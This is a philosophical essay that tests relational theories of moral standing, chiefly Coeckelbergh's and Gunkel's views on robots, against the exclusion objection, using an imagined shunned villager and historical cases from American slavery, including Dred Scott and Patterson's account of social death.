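# Relational accounts of moral standing and the problem of those whom others exclude

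## Moral standing and the claim that relations confer it

An entity has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, but hardly anyone thinks that someone who kicks a parked car wrongs the car, though he may wrong its owner. Most philosophers who try to explain this difference look for a feature that the dog has and the car lacks, such as the capacity to suffer. They hold the property-based view that an entity has moral standing because of its own features.

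Since about 2010 several philosophers of technology have defended another answer. The best known are Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Their view, relationalism, is that an entity has moral standing because of the relations in which others stand to it. They developed the idea mainly for robots and animals, but Coeckelbergh accepts in *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013) that it must apply to human beings too. Critics object that if relations confer standing, those whom others shun lose it (the exclusion objection), and any object that people grow attached to gains it (the over-inclusion objection).

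### Legal status, usefulness and special obligation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that an entity has moral standing when there are moral reasons, for that entity's own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. ("Moral status" is the more common phrase and typically means the same.) Utilitarians can use a thin version, on which the entity's interests count in the sum that determines the best action. Most other philosophers add that people owe the entity this treatment and wrong it when they withhold it. The thicker version matters here because the exclusion objection is about whether people who mistreat an outcast wrong him. Some philosophers also hold that standing comes in degrees, with "full" standing at the top. Without degrees, it would make little sense to worry that a robot might outrank a person.

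Legal status is different from moral standing. A company can own property and sue, and judges can allow this without supposing that the company matters for its own sake. People may also wrong a creature by hurting it even if the law gives it no protection. The two are easy to confuse in this debate because Gunkel writes about moral and legal standing side by side. Legislators and courts confer legal status by recognising someone or something as having it. The dispute is over whether anybody can confer moral standing in the same way.

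The usefulness of protecting something does not give it moral standing either. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because cruel habits might carry over into their treatment of other people. On this reasoning, people should protect a dog for the sake of human beings. Similarly, a parent who stops one child from smashing another's toy robot may have an excellent reason that has nothing to do with the robot's own sake.

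A special obligation is a duty owed because of a particular tie or history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent has at least two reasons not to kill her child: she is its parent, which binds only her, and the child has moral standing, which binds every moral agent, even an intelligent Martian. It may be worse for her to kill her own child than a stranger's, but the two children have the same standing. Partiality, or giving more weight to those one is close to, is also compatible with believing that everyone has equal standing. A father who saves his own daughter first need not believe that the other drowning children count for less.

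### The properties approach

Coeckelbergh (2012), in *Growing Moral Relations*, gave the name "properties approach" to the usual way of deciding who has moral standing. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set it out as an inference in three steps:

1. Property P is sufficient for moral standing S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. Therefore entity E has moral standing S.

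If the capacity to suffer is enough for moral standing, and hens have that capacity, then hens have moral standing. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first premise, which is a moral claim, or the second, which is a factual one. Peter Singer and Tom Regan, the two classic defenders of animals, disagree about the first premise. Singer follows Jeremy Bentham in choosing the capacity to suffer, while Regan chooses being "the subject of a life". Both still use the same form of argument, in which an animal has standing because it has a certain property.

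The three steps can only show that an entity has moral standing. Excluding a robot or a fish requires the stronger premise that nothing without P has standing, which someone who thinks that suffering is sufficient need not accept. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have this stronger premise in view, since they describe the approach as a procedure that also identifies which entities are mere things. Many philosophers do hold the premise, but the argument as written does not include it.

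Relationalists gave up on this procedure because they doubted that anyone could complete its first two steps. Philosophers do not agree on the property. Gunkel (2013), in *Mark Coeckelbergh*, a review of the 2012 book, reads the history of ethics as a long competition between rationality, speech, consciousness, sentience and suffering. The disagreement continues. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a chapter written against relationalism, favours rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness, which are very different from Bentham's test. Even philosophers who settle on one property must say how much of it is enough, since, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out, sentience and cognitive sophistication come in degrees. They would then have to find out who has the property. Most of the candidates are inner states, which nobody can observe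 directly in another, so it may be impossible to tell a machine that has them from one that simulates them.

These are real difficulties, but they do not show that standing depends on something other than properties. Even if nobody can tell whether a crab feels pain, its pain could still matter. People who worry about getting crabs wrong seem to assume that it would. Coeckelbergh recognizes part of the problem. He asks how anyone could be sure about an entity's relations either, and he accepts the philosopher Steve Torrance's remark that the demand for certainty belongs to the Cartesian tradition Coeckelbergh wants to leave. He answers that people who live with an animal or a machine already have a good deal of unspoken knowledge of it, and that philosophers have no reason to discount this knowledge in advance.

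The way people treat robots also motivates Coeckelbergh's account. Owners of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and elderly users of Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, usually know that their robot is a machine. They still stroke it, talk to it as people talk to babies, and take care that it does not fall. A defender of the properties approach can tell them that they are mistaken, but Coeckelbergh thinks that this explains nothing about what they are doing.

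### The reversal

On the properties approach, we first find out what an entity is and then work out how to treat it. Relationalists reverse this order. In their view, people first encounter others and respond to them, and in responding they already treat them as someone or as something. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim that people then justify the response by "finding" in the other the properties that supposedly prompted it. For example, a family takes in a stray dog and names it. If a visitor asks why the dog matters, they talk about its feelings, but they did not examine its feelings before letting it in. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh borrow a distinction from David Hume to say that relationalists derive the "is" from a prior "ought", whereas ethicists usually derive an "ought" from an "is".

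The claim that people respond to an entity before they judge its properties needs different support from the claim that this response, or the relation it belongs to, gives the entity its standing. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, grants that the first claim is probably right but denies that it makes properties unimportant to how one should treat others. His objection seems sound. A mother runs to a screaming baby before she has formed any opinion about infant pain, but the baby's pain may still be why she is right to run.

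Henrik Skaug Sætra, another critic, goes further and calls relationalism a disguised version of the property-based view, since how people relate to an entity depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to abolish properties, only to deny that anyone has access to them apart from how an entity appears within a social setting. They therefore argue that the property-based view is itself relationalism in disguise. This reply answers Sætra better than it answers Nyholm. Even if people know a baby's pain only as it appears to them, that limits their knowledge and leaves open whether the pain or their response to it makes neglect wrong.

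### What Coeckelbergh and Gunkel each claim

The two allies differ, and each has shifted over time. Coeckelbergh's *Robot Rights?* (2010) proposed to justify moral consideration by social relations, while leaving room for properties as they appear to people within those relations. *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Coeckelbergh asks there what has to be in place before an entity can appear to people as having standing, and he looks for the answer in language, culture, bodily life, place and religion. As Gunkel explains in his review, the book offers no rival theory of what moral standing really is. In his paper on machines (online 2013, in print 2014), Coeckelbergh adds that standing "grows" within relations and that nobody can simply declare or decide it. He does not claim there that robots have standing, and he doubts whether they will ever be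 "others" in the full sense. By 2023 he had moved towards the view that people help to create moral standing by declaring it, in the way that some utterances bring about what they state. This view is in tension with his earlier remark that nobody can simply declare standing.

Gunkel has concentrated more on machines. Shimizu, writing in Japanese, describes Gunkel's three books as a single project. *The Machine Question* (2012) asks whether machines could be moral agents or be owed anything. It draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that an encounter with another makes a demand on us before we know what the other is. *Robot Rights* (2018) attacks the human-centred idea of rights behind the question of whether robots can have any. A review on the LSE blog quotes its central idea, that any other entity is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us". In *Person,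 Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel argues that robots fit neither side of the old division between persons and things, and that their standing should depend on the roles they play in human society.

This work can be read modestly or ambitiously. On the modest reading, Coeckelbergh describes how people come to ascribe moral standing. A defender of the property-based view can accept this, because one can explain why people believe that an entity has standing without supposing that their belief gives it standing. On the ambitious reading, relations give an entity its standing, and only this is relationalism. Coeckelbergh's caution in 2012 suggests the modest reading. In the 2025 chapter, however, he and Gunkel write that standing is "decided and conferred" according to social relationships, which is hard to read in any but the ambitious way.

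### Three meanings of "relation"

It also matters which relations are said to confer moral standing. One candidate is a single person's attachment. Coeckelbergh imagines an elderly woman who is devoted to her Paro robot and regards it as a pet or a baby. He suggests that we then need to discuss the relation more than the robot's standing. That is sensible advice for a nursing home, but it doesn't settle whether the robot has moral standing. Her attachment does give the staff a reason not to throw the robot away, the obvious one being that this would hurt her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a general difficulty for philosophers who ground full moral standing in special relationships, such as Eva Kittay, for whom being someone's child is enough. A relationship gives reasons to the people in it, whereas moral standing is supposed to give reasons to everyone, even a Martian. A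 relationalist who starts from attachment therefore has to explain how one woman's affection could give a stranger reasons to act for the robot's own sake.

Some relational accounts base moral standing on a capacity for relationships rather than on actual ones. Some philosophers in the contractualist tradition, who understand morality as what people can justify to one another, tie standing to the ability to take part in relationships of mutual recognition. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that on this account a person whom everyone has abandoned on a desert island would keep full standing. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum similarly hold that the capacity to learn characteristically human activities from someone who rears one counts even if nobody ever does the rearing. The exclusion objection does not apply to such views. But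 they are property-based views, even when described in relational terms, because the capacity is a feature of the individual.

The remaining candidate is recognition by a society. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give the example of industrial farming, in which people define animals as raw material for food and clothing, while many of the same people treat dogs as members of the household. An animal's standing here rests on laws, trades, habits and ways of talking, not on the decision of any single owner or farmer. Coeckelbergh argues that standing of this sort has the stability of a social fact, so an individual cannot change it by thinking differently. Attachment can exist without recognition, since the woman with the Paro may love it in a home where everyone else calls it a toy. Coeckelbergh observes that other people's encouragement or disapproval shapes what she can feel for it, but he gives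 no rule for deciding whose relation counts when they conflict.

Because societies differ in whom they recognise, critics accuse relationalists of relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a person, group or culture, none of which is privileged. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject the label as critics use it. They appeal instead to what Charles Ess, a philosopher of digital media, calls ethical pluralism, the view that cultures share some norms but may rightly interpret and apply them differently.

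## The critics' argument that standing cannot depend on acceptance

If a society's recognition gives people moral standing, the society can presumably take it away again by withdrawing the recognition. Critics think that this cannot be right, and the exclusion objection is their argument. Let R be whichever relation the relationalist thinks confers standing, such as recognition or acceptance:

1. x has moral standing if and only if the members of a community stand in relation R to x.
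2. The members can end R by their own choice.
3. So they can end x's moral standing by their own choice.
4. Nobody can lose moral standing in that way.
5. So premise 1 is false.

R has to be a favourable relation. If any relation would do, shunning a man would give him standing, since people who shun someone put effort into avoiding him and so stand in a relation to him. Relationalists also need R to be favourable if they want to contrast farm animals with household dogs, because farmers stand in a relation to their pigs too.

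Relationalists' writings seem to commit them to premises 1 and 2. Vincent Müller, in *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), quotes Coeckelbergh's answer to the question of who constructs moral status ("We humans do") and Gunkel's claim that it depends on "how we decide" to respond to another. Coeckelbergh also wrote in *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of his 2010 work on robot rights, that moral consideration "must be seen as subject to change".

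Coeckelbergh denies that an individual can alter standing by thinking differently, and something can change without anyone being able to change it at will. But this is a weak defence against premise 2, because a whole community can do together what none of its members can do alone. The critics don't really need the word "choice" either. Suppose a village forgets about an old man who lives up the hill, without anyone deciding to. R has lapsed although he has not changed, and if premise 1 is true, he has lost his standing too.

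Premise 4 needs a similar clarification. Critics deny that a person could lose moral standing through a change that takes place only in other people. A mob may well end a man's standing by choosing to kill him, at least if the dead have no standing, but it does so by doing something to him.

### A town that shuns one resident

Suppose the residents of a remote town vote to shun Emil after a quarrel about a well. From then on, nobody greets him, sells him anything or answers when he speaks. He has no family elsewhere. In the second winter he breaks his leg in the market square, and people walk around him until dark.

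Most of us would say that the townspeople wrong Emil by leaving him there, and that they had been wronging him for a year. A relationalist who accepts premise 1 has trouble saying so. By the second winter nobody stands in R to Emil, so he has no moral standing, and the people who walk around him do not wrong him. They may still have other reasons to help, for example that callousness is a bad habit, but these are not reasons for Emil's sake.

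The relationalist's best answer is that the vote wronged Emil, because he still had standing when the residents voted to take it from him. The relationalist can compare this to murder, which wrongs the victim even though nobody is left to wrong afterwards. I think this is right about the vote, but it doesn't explain why it is wrong to ignore Emil in the market square. Unlike a murdered man, he can still feel, and he is lying on the ice asking for help. The answer also fails for a foundling whom the residents have ignored since she arrived, because on this view she never had any standing for them to take.

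Perhaps R fades over months as the residents get used to ignoring Emil, rather than ending with the vote. Then his standing fades too, and treatment that was seriously wrong in the first week becomes less wrong the longer the residents keep it up. A town that ignored Emil inconsistently, with the baker sometimes nodding to him out of habit, would wrong him more than a town that ignored him completely. A later apology would also be hard to make sense of. If the residents realise after twenty years that they were wrong, they will want to apologise for the night in the square as well as for the vote.

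This argument relies on a judgement about Emil's case that a determined relationalist could reject. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that our intuitions about standing tend to follow our verdicts about which entities have minds. He imagines a "Blockhead twin", a creature that behaves just like a particular human being, but only because a chip inside it lists a response to every possible input. Köhler thinks that the twin plainly has no mind, and that if a boulder were about to crush either the human being or the twin, we should save the human being. If we put Emil's Blockhead twin on the ice instead of Emil, the feeling that the passers-by are wronging someone largely goes away, even if the twin had once been just as welcome in the town. So it seems to be Emil's pain and fear that trouble us in the original case, not the loss of his place among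 his neighbours.

Premise 4 does not mention properties, and people can accept it without any theory of what standing depends on. So critics who use it are not assuming the property-based view in order to prove it, though a relationalist might object that they are. Relationalists also seem to need something like premise 4 when they complain that earlier moral theories *wrongly* left some people out.

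### Relations as sufficient and as necessary

The phrase "if and only if" in premise 1 combines the claim that R is sufficient for standing (x has standing *if* people stand in R to it) with the claim that R is necessary (x has standing *only if* they do). Critics need only the claim that R is necessary to conclude that Emil's standing ends when R does. The over-inclusion objection relies only on the claim that R is sufficient, which implies that a vacuum robot has standing if people are fond enough of it to stand in R to it.

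A relationalist who claims only that relations are sufficient for moral standing therefore escapes the exclusion objection but still faces over-inclusion. Several philosophers hold such views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "disjunctive" because an entity can qualify through either sophisticated cognitive capacities or a special relationship. Emil can plan, argue and build a staircase, so on these views he qualifies whatever his neighbours think of him.

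The claim that R is sufficient for standing does not, by itself, settle whether Emil keeps his standing once R has ended. To say that he does, the relationalist must name something else that gives it to him, and the obvious candidates are properties. But relationalists turned to relations because they doubted that philosophers could settle which property matters or find out who has it. They would now have to settle both questions for every outcast. This is easy enough in Emil's case, but it would be harder if the outcast were a crab.

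Köhler reads relationalism as a kind of "minimalism", the hope that we can state sufficient conditions for granting moral standing without taking sides in the philosophy of mind. Such a condition would let someone grant standing to a sociable robot without having a theory of consciousness. But it is useful only where the relation exists. If nobody relates to an entity, we still have to ask what is going on inside it.

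One could also hold that acceptance is necessary for standing but not sufficient, for instance by requiring both that an entity can suffer and that a community accepts it. This denies standing to vacuum robots, but Emil still lacks it because he does not meet the second condition.

Perhaps relations raise an entity's standing without creating it. According to the Encyclopedia, Bonnie Steinbock holds that being someone's child enhances standing in this way. On her view, a conscious being might already have some standing, and its relationship with a moral agent would give its rights full strength. This would not lower Emil's standing, because he is still somebody's child. But if the enhancing relation were acceptance by one's neighbours, the vote would lower it. The residents could not make it permissible to leave him on the ice for no reason, but by agreeing to ignore him they could make it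 less wrong, which is nearly as hard to believe as the original conclusion.

### Reasons for particular people

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, raise a problem that would arise even if the town had never turned against Emil. A special relationship gives reasons only to the people in it, but moral standing is supposed to give reasons to everyone. Suppose that we must not kill a human infant because we belong to the same species community. A Martian outside that community would have no such reason to spare the infant. We would also have no such reason to spare an infant ape, even if adult apes turned out to be cognitively sophisticated.

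Elizabeth Anderson's account, which Jaworska and Tannenbaum also discuss, has a strange result of this kind. She holds that to have rights a creature must be capable of reciprocal accommodation with moral agents, meaning roughly that it and they can adjust to each other. A rat may be incapable of this with most people but capable of it with someone who loves rats. If it met Anderson's other conditions, it could then have a right not to be killed by the rat lover but no such right against his neighbour. This may be reasonable to say about some rights, but it would be odd to say about whether the rat counts morally for its own sake.

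The problem also arises for Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, although the argument was not aimed at them and their R is closer to recognition by a society. Suppose a pedlar from another valley robs Emil a year before the vote, while Emil is still on good terms with everyone in town. The pedlar has never met Emil and belongs to no community that recognises him. If R gives reasons only to the people who stand in it, the pedlar does not wrong Emil.

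The relationalist can reply that a community's acceptance also binds outsiders. Communities sometimes create reasons for visitors, as when a tourist should not picnic on a war memorial even if the war means nothing to him. But he owes this to the people who care about the memorial, not to the stone. If the pedlar's case were like the tourist's, the pedlar would have wronged the townspeople by robbing someone they valued, and Emil would matter only as something they valued.

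I suspect that this problem and the exclusion objection have a common source. Reasons that come from a tie usually bind only the people who have the tie, and often only while they have it. A member of a choir can free herself from rehearsals by resigning. Some obligations outlast leaving, since a father who walks out still owes child support. But it would be very strange if he could not escape his special obligation by leaving, while a whole town could escape its duties to Emil by ignoring him.

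Jaworska and Tannenbaum allow that some philosophers who appeal to special relationships may not be trying to explain moral standing. Warren Quinn, for example, may only want to explain a strong right not to be killed that holds against only some agents. A relationalist could similarly discuss only what people owe to those they live with. Critics would have little reason to object, but the result would be a theory of special obligation rather than of moral standing.

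### Müller's pencils and Mosakas on social isolation

Müller makes the objection through what he calls "nasty" reconstructions of his opponents' reasoning. He starts from a valid inference: if I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral standing; I feel responsibility towards robots; therefore robots have moral standing. Then he replaces the robots with pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care, so his pencils would have moral standing too, which he finds "pretty close to absurd". He thinks the conclusion is no more plausible if I have reflected on my feeling of responsibility and want to have it, or if a whole society worships pencils. The worshippers can demand that the rest of us respect their pencils and customs, but we need not conclude that pencils have standing, just as we would not conclude that red-haired women lack it because some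 society thinks so.

Müller mentions the pencils and the red-haired women almost together, but the pencils are a case of over-inclusion and the women a case of exclusion. His inference about responsibility has no consequences for the women, because it starts from the claim that feeling responsible for something is enough to give it standing. That claim implies nothing about those for whom nobody feels responsible.

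Müller later supplies what is missing, when he discusses another philosopher, John Danaher, who would judge a robot's standing by its behaviour. Müller considers the conditional that if people believe robots have moral standing, then robots have it. He allows us to replace "believe" with "behave as if" or "relate to as if", so the conditional also covers relationalism. He then strengthens it to "if and only if", and says it is hard to see how anyone could accept the weaker version alone. Under the weaker version, our belief could give robots standing but could not take it away.

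This seems hasty to me. A government can have the power to make foreigners citizens without having the power to strip the native-born of their citizenship, because theirs has a different basis. Emil's standing may also have a different basis. Müller's doubt is more convincing about a robot whose only claim to standing is that people believe in it. Once they stop believing, nothing supports its standing, unless standing is permanent once given.

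Gunkel wrote that standing does not "necessarily" depend on what the other is in its essence. Müller quotes this passage but sets the qualification aside as artful hedging. If we take the word seriously, Gunkel left room for some entities to have standing because of what they are, which is enough for Emil. But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh later wrote, without this qualification, that standing is "decided and conferred" according to social relationships, so Müller's less charitable reading fits their joint work better.

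Müller proposes that a pencil, a teddy bear or a football flag can have "derived moral status", meaning that it deserves consideration because its owner does, and that someone who stamps on it does something to the owner. Such standing depends on other people's attitudes, which is acceptable for objects but would be a terrible account of Emil's standing. Müller concludes that letting underived standing depend on a human decision or attitude is "philosophically unfounded and dangerous". Only the argument that it is unfounded bears on premise 1, because relationalism could be true even if believing it would encourage people to shun their neighbours.

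Kęstutis Mosakas (2024), in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, calls the difficulty the problem of social isolation and treats it separately from partiality and from relativism. This separation is useful because Emil's case concerns a single town whose residents are unanimous, with no disagreement between cultures and nobody favouring his own family. A relationalist who had a complete answer to the charge of relativism would still have to address his case. Mosakas argues that relations cannot be the *sole* basis for moral consideration, and then considers a hybrid approach. His conclusion is therefore weaker than Müller's, and a relationalist who claims only that relations suffice could agree with it.

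Mosakas also objects to Coeckelbergh's advice that we compare how people relate to pigs in meat production with how they relate to pets, instead of asking what kind of animal a pig is. He thinks this comparison yields descriptive facts, from which we can't draw any conclusion without a further moral guideline. A visitor to Emil's town, for example, could record exactly how the residents treat Emil without learning whether they should treat him that way. *Dangerous liaisons*, an article about AI systems designed for social interaction, similarly calls for "further normative grounds" because our ways of morally relating to others are often mistaken.

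Mosakas himself holds that moral standing requires consciousness. This would exclude present-day robots if, as he thinks likely, they are not conscious. But he regards consciousness as necessary for standing, not sufficient, so the fact that Emil is conscious leaves open whether he has standing. Anyone who wants to explain why Emil keeps his standing on the ice has to say what is sufficient for it.

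### The premises that relationalists can deny

Premises 1, 2 and 4 cannot all be true, but the critics' argument does not show that premise 1 is the false one. Relationalists have tried to resolve the inconsistency in several ways.

Those who claim only that relations suffice for standing deny the "only if" in premise 1. Others read relationalism more modestly, as a description of how people come to ascribe standing, and replace the premise with the claim that the residents *regard* Emil as having standing if and only if they stand in R to him. It follows that they can stop regarding him as having standing, which is true and undisputed by critics.

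Other replies deny premise 2. One can choose a relation that nobody can end, such as Eva Kittay's relation of being somebody's child, since no vote can change the fact that Emil was somebody's child. But people cannot create that relation by growing fond of a robot, so it is of little use to relationalists who want to include robots. Followers of Levinas can say that R is the claim another makes on us, which we may ignore but cannot cancel. Ethical pluralists can appeal to norms that all communities share. But the residents can still shun Emil when a norm forbids it, so premise 2 is false only if R consists at least partly in standards that the town does not control.

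One can also deny premise 4 and accept that Emil has lost his standing. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, reports Mosakas's suggestion that a relationalist might call moral standing a mere "construct" which reflects different agents' reasons and dispositions. This means rejecting the kind of "realist" position that Torrance (2014) develops in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* as an alternative to the social-relational one. Someone who responds this way can still deplore the vote, but has to accept that nobody wronged Emil in the square.

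Finally, relationalists point out that people who excluded slaves or disabled people often justified this by appealing to a property such as rationality. This reply denies none of the premises, and premises 1, 2 and 4 would be inconsistent even if it were entirely right about the history. It is an objection to the property-based view. If it succeeds, critics can no longer assume that people like Emil would be safer in a town that based moral standing on properties.

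## Slaves, outgroups and disabled people as test cases

Emil's town is imaginary, so a relationalist may distrust our intuitions about it. Critics can also appeal to people whom real societies refused to recognize as having moral standing, and slaves are their usual example. But slaves were not shunned as Emil was. Their owners fed them, named them, fathered children by them and went to great trouble to get them back when they ran away. A relationalist therefore can't say that slaves stood in no relation to their owners, and has to say which relation they lacked. The same question arises for the outsiders whom close-knit groups look down on, and for people with cognitive disabilities.

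### Dred Scott

Dred Scott was a slave who sued for his freedom, and in 1857 the United States Supreme Court decided that he could not sue in a federal court. Howard's *Report of the Decision of the Supreme Court of the United States* gives the facts that both sides accepted. Scott's owner, an army surgeon named Emerson, took him in 1834 from Missouri, a slave state, to Illinois, which prohibited slavery, and two years later to Fort Snelling, in territory where Congress had also prohibited it. There Scott married Harriet, whom Emerson had bought from another officer, with Emerson's consent. The couple had two daughters, and Emerson eventually sold the whole family to John Sandford. When Scott sued Sandford for assaulting him, his wife and his daughters, Sandford answered that he had only "gently laid his hands upon" people he owned.

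Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote for the majority that Scott was not a citizen, because the founders had not meant to include black people, slave or free, among the people of the United States. He wrote that white people at that time regarded black people as "beings of an inferior order" who had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". In context, Taney was reporting what he thought the founders' generation believed, though readers often take the remark about rights for his own opinion. He added that the court had no business judging whether the founders' laws were just. He nevertheless let their generation's belief settle the case, and concluded that black people had only such rights as "those who held the power and the Government might choose to grant them".

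Taney denied Scott citizenship, a legal status that governments can grant or withhold. But the belief he attributes to the founders' generation goes further, since he calls it "an axiom in morals as well as in politics". If he was right about them, white Americans in 1776 kept black people out of court and also thought, or claimed to think, that a white man could do what he liked to a black man without wronging him.

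Two justices dissented. Benjamin Curtis pointed out that free black men had voted in several of the original states, so not everyone can have shared the belief. John McLean argued that one person can own another only where a local law allows it, and that a slave is not a mere chattel, because he "bears the impress of his Maker". On McLean's reading of the law, Scott became free by living on free soil and stayed free for fourteen years after he returned to Missouri, until the state's highest court abandoned its precedents in 1852. It would be absurd to say that Scott's moral standing changed with his legal status. A relationalist can agree, since Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are interested in recognition through habits and ways of talking as well as laws. But habits and ways of talking also differed between Illinois and Missouri, though less sharply.

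Taney writes that the founders' generation thought black people "unfit to associate with the white race, either in social or political relations". Yet his own evidence suggests that people of the two races associated all the time. He cites a Maryland law of 1717 under which a free black person who married a white person could become a slave for life, and a Massachusetts law of 1705 that forbade such marriages. Legislators probably would not have passed these laws if such marriages never happened. They were trying to prevent a particular relation, one in which a black person could make claims on a white person as a husband or wife can.

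Some defenders of slavery described it as a relationship. In a pamphlet edition of the ruling, which the Library of Congress holds as *The Dred Scott decision*, one writer calls slavery a "natural relation" and compares it to the relations between the sexes and between parents and children. He says it "sprung spontaneously from the necessities of human society" and that the colonies merely regulated it. He also claims that whites were superior, so he is not relying on the relation alone. Still, the passage should worry anyone who assumes that asking how people are related is always kinder than asking what they are like.

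### Slavery as social death

The sociologist Orlando Patterson's *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) is the best-known account of what slaves lacked. It compares slaveholding societies from ancient Greece to the American South and defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons".

Patterson uses "domination" to mean that the master's power was close to total and rested on force. In 1829 Thomas Ruffin, a judge in North Carolina, ruled that a man who deliberately wounded a slave he had hired had committed no crime, and wrote that the "power of the master must be absolute". Natal alienation is the loss of every claim that people ordinarily have by birth on parents, children, ancestors or a community. Patterson argues that slaves were also dishonoured, because they had no power and no name of their own to defend, and could defend only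 their master's name.

Patterson calls people in this position "socially dead", but he stresses that slaves had strong ties among themselves. These ties were "never recognized as legitimate or binding". American slaves lived as couples and loved their children, but an owner could sell one partner without the other, and parents had no right to keep their children. Patterson quotes a former slave, Mr. Reed, whose older sister was tied up and whipped by their owner for breaking a clock. Their parents and the other children stood there, and "none could come to her rescue".

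So Mr. Reed's sister had contact with other people, affection and a family, but she had no claim that her owner and his neighbours would accept as binding on them. The Scotts were in the same position. Emerson had permitted their marriage, but he could still have sold Harriet and kept her husband.

Historians have objected that Patterson relies too much on the masters' view of slavery. Brown (2009) writes that the enslaved "often made a social world out of death itself", and he describes a slave funeral as "an act of accounting, of reckoning". Relationalists can point out that the enslaved recognised one another, even if no white person in their district recognised them. If recognition by one's own community is enough for moral standing, they never lost it.

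The slaves' owner, however, did not belong to that community. The relationalist has to add that when some people recognise a man, their recognition gives everyone else reasons to respect him, including those who refuse to recognise him. The case of the pedlar who robs Emil shows how hard this is to explain. The reply also helps only slaves who had other slaves around them. A captive whom a household bought alone, far from home, could get recognition only from that household, and Patterson's main point is that the household would not give it.

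### Which relations could confer standing

On a relational account, the relation R that confers standing has to be a favourable one. If close involvement of any kind were enough, slaves would have had standing and their owners would have wronged them, which is the right result. But pigs on an industrial farm would have standing too, and so might the farmer's plough.

Affection is no better as a basis for moral standing. Patterson repeats the story of Grace Gibson, a former slave from South Carolina. A man she called Marster Bob gave her to Miss Ada, her young mistress, as a birthday present. Gibson recalled that Miss Ada's eyes twinkled "like a star", and that Miss Ada took her to her room and made a great fuss of her. There is no reason to doubt Miss Ada's sincerity, but she seems to have liked Gibson as a child likes a new doll, while owning her. If this affection had given Gibson her moral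 standing, Miss Ada could have taken it away by losing interest in her.

Gunkel's more recent proposal, that a robot's standing should depend on the role it plays in human society, has a similar problem. A society may depend on the people who fill a role without granting them any claim against being killed. Slaves often had important roles. The Janissaries, for instance, were slave soldiers of the Ottoman sultans, and some became powerful. Patterson quotes an old description of them as men whom the sultan could "raise without Envy and destroy without Danger".

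The relations that slaves had with their masters were compatible with whipping and selling them. Patterson's analysis suggests a better candidate for the relation that confers standing, one in which each party accepts that the other can make claims on him. Masters refused slaves this relation, which explains why kindness was not enough. But if standing comes from this relation, slaves had no standing with respect to their masters, and the masters did not wrong them.

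Perhaps the masters recognised their slaves without admitting it. They gave orders, punished disobedience and expected loyalty. The historian George Rawick, whom Patterson quotes, describes whipping in the South as a conscious device to impress on slaves that they were slaves, a purpose that makes sense only if slaves could understand it. McLean made a similar point when he wrote that a slave is "amenable to the laws of God and man". On this reply, the masters already treated their slaves as people responsible for their actions, but refused to be accountable to them.

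This reply is good because it lets a relationalist condemn the masters by their own conduct. But their conduct shows only that they knew their slaves had minds, and someone can know this without accepting that he owes them anything. A kidnapper who threatens his hostage is also addressing someone who can understand him. If his threats are enough to give the hostage a claim on him, it is hard to see any reason for this except that the hostage can understand and suffer.

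The relationalist also has to explain why being able to make claims matters more than being cherished. The natural explanation appeals to facts about the slave, who had a will of his own, a body that felt the whip and children he did not want to lose. A relationalist can rightly point out that nobody has children or makes claims alone, but a slave could feel the whip whether or not anyone acknowledged his pain.

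### Outsiders and the socially connected

Miss Ada's owning class was close-knit, and people who are close to one another may find it easier to disregard everyone else. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley tested this idea in *Social Connection Enables Dehumanization* (2012). They reasoned that people need company, and that those who have enough of it have less motive to consider what strangers think and feel. They use "dehumanise" to mean attributing less of a human mind to someone or treating him as less than human.

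They ran four experiments. In some, one group thought about a person they were close to, while a control group did something neutral. Pacific Standard's *Strong Social Bonds Promote Health, Belonging — and Torture* describes a control task about shopping. Participants who had been thinking about someone close were less ready to attribute humanlike mental states to members of other groups, especially distant ones. The last experiment had 59 participants. According to the Kellogg School (2011), where Waytz taught, each participant sat in a room with either a friend or a stranger, looked at photographs of eleven detainees and rated how acceptable it would be to torture them. Those with a friend in the room dehumanised the detainees more and were more willing to approve of torture.

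The laboratory participants denied the detainees some degree of mind, and some protection from torture, by choosing a number on a scale rather than by using language like Taney's. Waytz and Epley suggest, however, that tightly knit groups such as military units may be especially likely to "treat their adversaries as subhuman animals".

The evidence for this is thin. If half of the 59 participants sat with a friend, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect only if the effect was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for social psychology. Experiments this small also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Epley and other colleagues had reported in 2008 that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in nonhuman objects, as the same theory predicts. In *Insufficient evidence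 of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated that study with a plan registered in advance and did not confirm its finding. This does not refute Waytz and Epley, but it gives us less reason to trust the theory behind their prediction.

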